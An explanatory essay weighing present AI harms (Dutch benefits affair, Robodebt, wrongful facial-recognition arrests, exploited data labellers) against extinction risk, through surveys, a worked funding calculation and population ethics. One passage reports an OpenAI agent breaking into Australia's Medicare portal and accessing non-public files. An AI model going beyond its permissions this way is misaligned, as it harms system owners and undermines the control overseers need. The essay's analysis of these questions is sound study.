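# Reasons of justice and priority for ranking present AI harms above extinction risk

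## What is being ranked, and which reasons are reasons of value

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two concerns that compete for money, staff and political attention. Present AI harms are the injuries that AI and other automated decision systems already cause, such as wrongful accusations, discrimination and exploited labour. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Some people rank present harms first, for different reasons. Many think that extinction through AI is improbable, or that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Others appeal to justice and hold that the people whom AI is injuring now should be helped first, however probable extinction is. Authors often give both kinds of reason in the same paragraph, but evidence that extinction is more likely than it seemed would weaken the argument from improbability without weakening the argument from justice.

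Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, give an example of present harm. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles to wrongly accuse families of fraud and demand large sums back, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

### The 2023 statement and the reply to it

The dispute took its present form on 30 May 2023, with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence does not rank extinction above the harms AI already does, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the effects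 that people across the world already feel.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They argued that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent", so they claimed greater urgency but not greater importance. They and the signatories disagree partly about what "priority" means. The signatories asked for extinction risk to be included among global priorities. Lazar and colleagues take global priorities to be humanity's most important and most urgent problems, so a very grave danger does not count as one if it is not urgent.

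Most of their supporting reasons are empirical claims, which evidence could overturn. They argue that a person who uses AI recklessly or maliciously could cause any harm people fear from a rogue AI, and would probably do so sooner. They also argue that runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, which they think most signatories believe too, while measures against today's harms are already available. They add that we have no reason to trust a society that avoids its present problems to handle harder ones later, and that the regulation industry leaders were proposing would entrench those leaders' power.

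Some of what Lazar and colleagues write is about value. They say that existing systems already do "much more concentrated harm", and that AI will worsen inequality and undermine freedom. They want more power for groups that had long warned of AI's dangers to society but received little attention. But they do not argue that a concentrated harm outweighs an equally large dispersed one, or that a victim's poverty makes the injury count for more. They also write that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. This is partly a debating point, but it suggests that their own order of urgency would change if the danger were near.

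*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives the now common form of the objection, under the name "distraction argument". The argument is that a focus on improbable but enormous risks draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that are already happening and that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. It rests on two factual claims, that extinction is improbable and that work on it takes resources from other work. The disproportionate harm to marginalised communities adds a reason to help only if injuries to people who are already badly off matter more, or if someone owes those people something, and this short form of the argument leaves that premise unstated.

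The dispute flared up again in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces this to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade. Franzen worries more about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that existential risk (a wider term, which usually includes permanent collapse as well as extinction) deserves "some attention", but objects to fixation on it. Grossman's leading example of present harm is the bombing of an elementary school in Iran, which killed over 100 children. Grossman attributes it to the US military's over-reliance on AI for choosing targets. Grossman also calls the apocalyptic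 scenarios fantasies, and anyone who believes that can rank them second without a theory of justice.

### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the 2023 reply with two others, and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest factual case for putting other harms first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will spread slowly and stay controllable, like electricity or the internet, but they do not mean that its effects will be small.

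Their argument about speed separates four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and society reorganises itself around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a leap in what a model can do in the laboratory does not produce an equal leap in the world. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around the production line. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

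On control, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and they place the main defences outside the system, such as network security and financial controls. They accept that AI might act against the intent of its developer or user on a catastrophic scale, but they call this risk "speculative", meaning that research may yet show that the true risk is zero. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected their ignorance of whether the asteroid was on course to hit, and further observation settled the matter. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, since more observation is unlikely to settle it.

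They rank a set of systemic risks first: entrenched bias and discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, concentrated power, a weaker press, mass surveillance and the decline of democracies. Several of these are forecasts, so the list covers more than present AI harms. They hold that these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones "if AI is normal technology", and they give a causal reason, which is that these risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests.

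Values play a smaller part in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that how bad someone thinks extinction would be may depend on their moral views, particularly on whether they count all the people who would then never live. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a value, but it limits what governments may do about extinction risk, such as requiring licences for AI models, and does not give present victims priority over anyone else. Near the end, they list assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools, predictions "and (possibly) values" as the parts of a worldview, which makes values only a possible part. They quoted the sentence again in a September 2025 guide for readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology,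 where they described the core of their thesis as a causal framework. According to this framework, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many points at which to intervene.

They have since treated it as a view that events could refute. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, stands by the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves its own design. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think many of the framework's distinctive claims have held up, but concede that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

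Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents also argue mostly about facts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses, four of which are factual: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible, and that control is enough without alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend). The other two are rules for acting under uncertainty: that one may give speculative risks lower priority, and that one should not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate. A reader could accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts and still think these are bad rules.

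### Grounds of fact and grounds of value

A factual reason for ranking present harms first is a claim about probability, timing or the effect of a remedy, such as "extinction is improbable" or "nothing we could fund today would reduce the risk". A reason of value is a claim about whom one ought to help, and it would favour present victims even if everyone agreed on the probabilities and on what each remedy achieves. Actual disputes are seldom about values alone, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists both differing standards of evidence and differing risk priorities among the sources of disagreement.

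Once people agree on the figures, the simplest way to rank two options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 people counts for as much as saving five people for certain. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI risk because forecasters have neither a stock of similar past events nor a precise model to draw on, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is an objection to the numbers used in the calculation. Someone who objects for reasons of value may reject the calculation itself, or the way it assigns value to outcomes, and better numbers would not answer that objection.

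Philosophers often put objections of this sort in terms of claims. A claim, which some authors call a complaint, is a person's moral demand to be helped, and it is stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose. Suppose a pharmacist has time to serve only one of two customers before closing. The customer who needs insulin for the night has a stronger claim than the one who wants hay-fever tablets.

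Aggregation means adding up the claims of different people, so that many small claims can outweigh a few large ones. For example, a bus driver with forty passengers on board could wait two minutes for someone who would otherwise miss a hospital appointment. Someone who aggregates weighs the missed appointment against eighty minutes of the passengers' time, and may conclude that the driver should leave. Someone who refuses to aggregate weighs it against two minutes, the most any one passenger would lose.

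The remaining pair of terms is ex ante and ex post. Judging an act ex ante means considering each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while judging it ex post means considering how people fare in the possible outcomes. Suppose ten friends in a holiday house with nine beds draw straws to decide who sleeps on the floor. Ex ante, each has a one in ten chance of a bad night, and nobody has much to complain of. Ex post, one of them has a bad night in every possible outcome. (Narayanan and Kapoor use the terms as regulators do, for measures that act before or after damage occurs.) The distinction matters a great deal for extinction. Ex ante, a slight cut in the risk gives each living person a slightly better chance of survival, which looks like a very small claim. Ex post, in the outcome where the cut prevents extinction, each of those people has a whole life at stake.

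There are five value grounds for ranking present harms above extinction risk, and a person can hold any one of them and reject the others. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Some people hold that identified victims, particular people known to face a harm, should take priority over statistical victims, the unknown people who will make up a predicted number. Believers in redress hold that those responsible for a wrong owe it to the people they wronged to stop it, repair it or compensate for it, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. Opponents of aggregation deny that many small claims can together outweigh a few large ones. Others deny that possible future people, who will exist only if humanity survives or if someone makes certain choices, have any claims, which removes much of the weight that longtermists give to extinction.

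### Problems, budgets and duties

People who agree on both facts and values can still seem to disagree about priority, because the word covers several questions. One is which problem is greater overall. The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk were addressing something like this question when they listed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A funder usually faces the narrower question of where the next unit of money or effort would do the most good. The answer depends on how much others already spend and whether useful work remains to be funded, so it can favour the smaller problem. Kapoor and Narayanan rank options this way when they judge that further investment in controlling AI agents is more likely to be effective than further investment in aligning them. A foundation choosing between redress for 1,000 people and a small cut in extinction risk faces the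 same kind of question.

We can also ask what a particular agent must do. The Dutch tax authority owed repayment to the families it had wrongly accused, and would have owed it even if extinction were by far the greatest problem in the world. A company that builds the most powerful models may also have duties concerning extinction risk that a welfare office does not. Lazar and colleagues' demand that worried executives shut down their data centres concerns duties of this sort, although they make it in an argument about global priorities.

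Brauner and Chan, who helped to construct the 2023 statement and gather signatures for it, call the opposition between present and future harms a false dichotomy. They argue that both arise because nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and because competition with little accountability pushes systems into use without sufficient checks. They cite a health-care algorithm that used past spending to estimate need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. If they are right about the causes, some measures would reduce both kinds of harm, and independent audits of AI companies are a good candidate. Deciding which problem is greater then matters less, but they concede that work on the two problems sometimes differs. Repaying a wrongly accused family does nothing to keep a future AI system under control, so a funder with one sum to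 spend still has to decide how much that family should get.

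## Setting out the two options: victims, severity, chances and cost

### Whether the options compete

If the distraction argument is right, present victims pay for every headline about extinction, whatever any one funder decides.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (Noema, July 2023), gives the most explicit account of how a focus on extinction would draw resources away from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every problem, and funders have to pick priorities. People also take cues from one another about where to direct their limited attention, so a whole field can end up focused on the same thing. Richards and colleagues therefore think that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" less attention and money for dealing with biased decisions, privacy, effects on workers and the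 misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They add that rules written with a future superintelligence in mind may suit today's problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of models might help to prevent a rogue system but hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to stop monopolies. They do not want research on extinction to end, and they expect some of it to pay off soon, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour.

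"Necessarily" is too strong. If attention and money are scarce, whatever goes to extinction risk must come from somewhere, but it need not come from present AI harms. Richards and colleagues themselves name climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among the causes that might lose out. Alarm about one danger of a technology might also make people more curious about its other dangers, and we would need evidence to know which of these happens.

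Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who want to regulate themselves dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing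 risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that extinction risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though they allow for some distraction. A developer worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. Much of their evidence consists of single examples, and a handful of bills cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also spend most of their reconstruction of the argument on hype and executives, whereas Richards and colleagues need only the premise that attention and money are scarce. Swoboda and colleagues reply that these are "not always zero-sum",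 which is true but leaves open how often they are.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

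The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. One result suggested that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They looked for the effect again in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, and did not find it. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

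This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants could give both kinds of harm high ratings, and nobody asked them to divide a budget between the two. They also rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, which suggests that a ten-point scale cannot capture how much the two differ in size. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that extinction monopolises public attention. In tests on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose when messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

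*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Work on present harms still attracted money after extinction entered the news. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for it. They might have given more without the extinction debate, but nobody can observe that. A funder can check whether two proposals would draw on the same money, staff or legislative time. The money the Dutch treasury sets aside for wrongly accused parents would not otherwise pay for research on AI control, so ranking one problem above the other would not change how it is spent. A foundation with a general AI programme may well have to choose between the two.

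### Four documented cases of present harm

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and estimate that individual and local harms affect thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. The number of incidents is a poor guide to the number of victims, since one entry may concern a single arrest and another an entire benefits system. Cases that courts or official inquiries have examined are more useful for judging severity.

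In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the tax authority accused parents of fraud over errors as small as a missing signature and reclaimed the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the agency handling compensation had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had low incomes or a migrant background. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality as an indicator in a system that automatically marked applications as risky, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Some families lost their homes. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children of affected parents who had been placed in care, although it later found that similar families outside the affair were about as likely to have a child placed in care. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each recognised parent at least €30,000 and relief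 from debts. The wrongful accusations began years before the automated system came into use, and the policy of reclaiming the whole benefit caused much of the harm, so only part of it can be attributed to an algorithm.

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight. It used no machine learning. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half, appeared to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about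 A$751 million of it.

The people pursued were current or former welfare recipients, many of whom no longer had payslips from years earlier. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It had taken evidence from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Robodebt counts as a present AI harm only because the term includes automated decision systems that don't use machine learning, and a narrower definition would exclude one of the largest cases on record.

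Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition matches are far fewer. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours because software had matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a shoplifter. In 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to rules that forbid arrests based on a match alone. No agency keeps an official count, but the Washington Post had found at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025, and nearly all of the victims were Black. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019 help explain this pattern, since many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

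Data workers, who label the text and images on which developers train AI, are the hardest group to count. In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI's contractor Sama had paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Only a few dozen people worked on that contract. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do all kinds of online gig work, but gives no reliable figure for how many of them label data or see disturbing material. Some workers reported lasting psychological harm. No court or government has arranged repair for them comparable to the Dutch or Australian schemes, and the chain of contractors makes it harder to say who owes it.

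### Estimates of extinction risk

Published estimates range from a fraction of one per cent to well over half, partly because people have answered different questions. The outcome is sometimes extinction, sometimes extinction or permanent loss of control, and sometimes the death of a tenth of humanity. Only some of the questions have an end date.

The figure that journalists quote most often, 5%, is the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. They gave a probability, with no end date, that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The models probably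 repeat what people have written, as Kauk warns, so their agreement is no reason to raise an estimate.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, so most had presumably decided long before that the danger was serious.

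In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

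| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, same tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
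| Experts, May–June 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, May–June 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

Only the 2022 tournament estimates are for extinction specifically, and they are the oldest in the table. The gap between the tournament's two groups is not unusual. In an adversarial collaboration by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics at 0.12%.

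Individual researchers have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from the debate that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A funder who hopes to bring about regulation cannot use that figure as it stands, because it applies only if the effort fails.

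O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that it was a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides their uncertainty. In mid-2024 the team asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and received more than 3,700 answers. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. These results are compatible with the median of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is almost certain to happen. The answers give a funder some information about researchers' priorities, but no probability to use in a calculation.

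*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to putting both sides on one scale. The study asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities, over the five years to 2030. The top level of severity, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of reaching that level if nobody takes further precautions. Even with practical precautions, they gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance each. But the scale does not distinguish a million deaths from eight billion, and it puts a large financial loss on the same level as either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

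### Incidents that belong on both sides

Some events both cause harm now and provide evidence about later dangers. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about how long the company took to disclose the breach, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

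The breach seems a minor present harm compared with Robodebt, since nobody is known to have lost money or liberty. It matters more as evidence that a leading company could not keep its own agent out of a government system. That should make us somewhat less confident that developers can control more capable agents, though reading restricted files is very far from killing everyone. Research on keeping agents within their permissions could prevent more breaches like this and might also reduce extinction risk, so a funder who counts only one of these benefits will undervalue it.

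There is also a large middle ground between present harms and extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Someone who compares only the two extremes leaves out such events.

### The funder's choice

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A funder has two options, either of which would use all of its money. Lifetime well-being, meaning how well a person's whole life goes, runs from 0 to 100.

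Option P pays for redress for 1,000 people whom a benefits system wrongly penalised. It raises each of them from 20 to 30.

Option X pays for work that cuts by *d* the chance that AI kills everyone. Each of the 8 billion people now alive has a lifetime total of 70 if extinction does not happen and 40 if it does, because they have already lived part of their lives.

With no special weight for the worse off, for victims of injustice or for anyone else, a point of well-being counts the same whoever receives it. The value of each option is then the number of people multiplied by the gain to each, and for option X also by *d*:

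- Option P: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 points.
- Option X: *d* × 8 billion × 30 = *d* × 240 billion points.

The two options rank equal when *d*, the cut in extinction risk, is 10,000 ÷ 240 billion, or 1 in 24 million. This is the break-even reduction. Option X ranks higher if the funder's money would cut the risk by more than this, and option P ranks higher if it would cut the risk by less. The figure is so small because extinction would affect 8 million times as many people as option P helps, and each would lose three times as much as each person helped by option P gains.

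The calculation leaves out everyone who is not yet born, so the result does not depend on longtermism. The funder also does not need to know how likely extinction is, which helps when estimates differ as widely as those in the table. The total risk still affects how hard the reduction is to achieve. If AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, a cut of 1 in 24 million removes one part in 720,000 of the risk. If the chance is 0.38%, the same cut removes about one part in 91,000.

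Redress at the Dutch minimum of €30,000 each would cost €30 million for 1,000 people. If the total risk is 3%, a thousand grants of €30 million, or €30 billion in all, would together have to remove only about 0.14% of the danger for each grant to match option P. Many people will think that easily achievable. Others will doubt that money can do even this much, and can point to broad agreement at the February 2026 summit that AI safety was short of talent, not funds.

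The well-being figures are also open to dispute. They treat raising three people by ten points each as equal to saving one person from extinction, which is generous to redress, because €30,000 does not undo ten years of debt and fear. The break-even reduction would halve to 1 in 48 million if redress raised each person by five points, and double to 1 in 12 million if it raised them by twenty.

### Mistakes in comparing the options

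People often make the mistake of comparing the whole of one problem with a single action on the other. At a 3% risk, extinction has an expected loss of 7.2 billion points for people now alive, which makes the 10,000 points from option P look trivial. But the money needed to compensate 1,000 people would reduce the risk only by *d*, not remove it. The same mistake can favour present harms. Ten points for each of Robodebt's 433,000 victims would total 4.33 million points, and a research grant would have to cut extinction risk by about 1 in 55,000 to match that. This comparison would be right only if the grant money could also compensate all the victims.

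The remedy for a present harm can be uncertain even when the harm is not. The Dutch tax authority wronged these parents, but a given payment may not reach them in time or put their lives back in order, and the Dutch repair scheme was still deciding claims five years after it began. If option P has only a 50% chance of working, and does nothing when it fails, its expected value falls to 5,000 points and the break-even reduction falls to 1 in 48 million. A funder must also consider what would have happened without the payment. If the government would have paid the same people the same amount a year later, a private payment gets them the money a year sooner and perhaps saves the treasury some money.

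The value of *d* already includes the chance that the work fails. Suppose that a research project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that success would cut extinction risk by 1 in 10,000. Then *d* is 1 in 10 million, which is above the break-even value. Marking option X down again for being speculative would count the same doubt twice. The estimate must also include the ways the project could make matters worse. For instance, a technique for controlling AI could encourage companies to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. If that danger outweighs the expected benefit, *d* is negative, and option P is the better choice however bad extinction would be.

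## Deciding whether possible future people count

The break-even reduction of 1 in 24 million is based only on the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have come after them. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should largely determine what we do now, think this is by far the greater part of the loss. Many of their critics think that preventing these births would not be a loss, because nobody would suffer it.

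### Why extinction might be far worse than 8 billion deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone would agree that peace is best and extinction worst. Parfit asked which is greater, the difference between peace and the 99% war or the difference between the 99% war and extinction. The first is 99 times as great in deaths, and Parfit expected most people to choose it. He thought the second was very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild. Civilisation has existed for only a few thousand years and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so extinction would end civilisation's history near its beginning.

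Later writers estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a conservative estimate of 10 million billion (10^16). If that is right, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), put the expected number of future lives at 10^24 or more. They also tested their argument with a much lower figure of 100 trillion (10^14), which is 10 billion people a century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species.

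The best-known form of the argument, set out in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, has three premises: the expected future population is enormous, future lives will be good on average, and, other things being equal, a future with more good lives is better. The first premise is a forecast, and the second is largely one too. The third is a value judgement, and people who leave possible future people out of the comparison reject it.

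In the funder's choice, suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives, each with a lifetime well-being of 70. Zero must now mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Option P, redress for 1,000 people, is still worth 10,000 points. Option X is worth *d* times the sum of two amounts:

- People now alive: 8 billion × 30 = 240 billion points.
- Future people: 100 trillion × 70 = 7,000 trillion points.

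Counting possible people makes option X about 29,000 times as valuable, so the break-even reduction falls from 1 in 24 million to about 1 in 700 billion. Some philosophers think that a new life makes the world better only if its well-being exceeds a critical level. Even if that level were as high as 60, so that each future person added 10 points instead of 70, the break-even reduction would be 1 in 100 billion.

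### Grounds for leaving possible people out

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which deals with the risk of a physics experiment destroying the Earth, contains a similar calculation, in which counting a billion years of future lives multiplies the cost of destruction by ten million. But the paper raises an obvious difficulty with treating those lives as a separate cost: "a cost to whom?"

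On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A man who dies at 40 loses the years he would have had, but someone who is never conceived loses nothing, since there is no such person. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised this view in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Most people who agree with Narveson think a couple who could have a happy child do no wrong by staying childless, but also think it would be wrong to conceive a child they knew would live in constant agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry.

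Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing well-being to promises. Anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, we have reason to make a person's life go well if that person exists, but no reason to create people so that their lives can go well. We do have reason not to create a miserable person, because that would be like making a promise we know we will break.

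Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) using a different theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong: the loss of future happy people, the loss of rational life and civilisation, the pain and early death of people now living, and their distress at knowing that humanity was ending. People who will never exist cannot reject a principle, and a civilisation has no standpoint from which to reject one, so only the last two, which are harms to people who exist, can make extinction wrong. Extinction would therefore wrong no one if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody minded. If an AI system killed everyone, the wrong would be to the 8 billion people it killed, for the same reasons that make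 any killing wrong.

*Extinction of the human species* reports that some critics of longtermism also make the distraction argument about hypothetical future lives. That argument could be true even if future people counted fully. Other critics accept that future people have claims but deny that anyone may add those claims together. This objection to aggregation would apply to living people too.

### Objections to leaving them out

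The crudest version of the view counts only people who exist now, and few people can hold it consistently. tlevin's 2022 forum post *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* describes an official who spends a year improving the kindergarten curriculum. The reform takes six years to reach classrooms, so the five-year-olds who benefit did not exist during the work. If only existing people mattered, the official should have worked on the second-grade curriculum instead. The view also implies that someone who leaves broken glass on a path does nothing wrong if an eight-year-old steps on it ten years later, because the child was not yet born when the glass was left.

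Commenters on the post replied that these children were going to exist whatever the official or the hiker did. One can count everyone who will exist in any case and leave out only people whose existence depends on the choice. The examples don't refute this version, but it still excludes almost everyone longtermists want to count, because when a measure prevents extinction, all later generations exist only because of it.

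Parfit's non-identity problem is harder to answer. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive. Any large policy changes this for so many couples that within a century or two the population consists of different people from those who would otherwise have been born. Suppose a government lets automated systems entrench discrimination, and people born 150 years later have worse lives because of it, though still lives worth living. Under another policy those people would never have existed. The government has therefore made none of them worse off, and on a strict person-affecting view it did them no wrong. This should worry anyone who ranks present AI harms first partly because AI may entrench inequality for generations.

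A defender can reply that an act may violate people's rights even if they would not have existed without it. Or the defender can give up the strict view and say that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is better if those who exist are the ones who would have better lives. Neither reply implies that it is better for more people to exist. The defender can therefore condemn the government and still deny that the births prevented by extinction are a loss.

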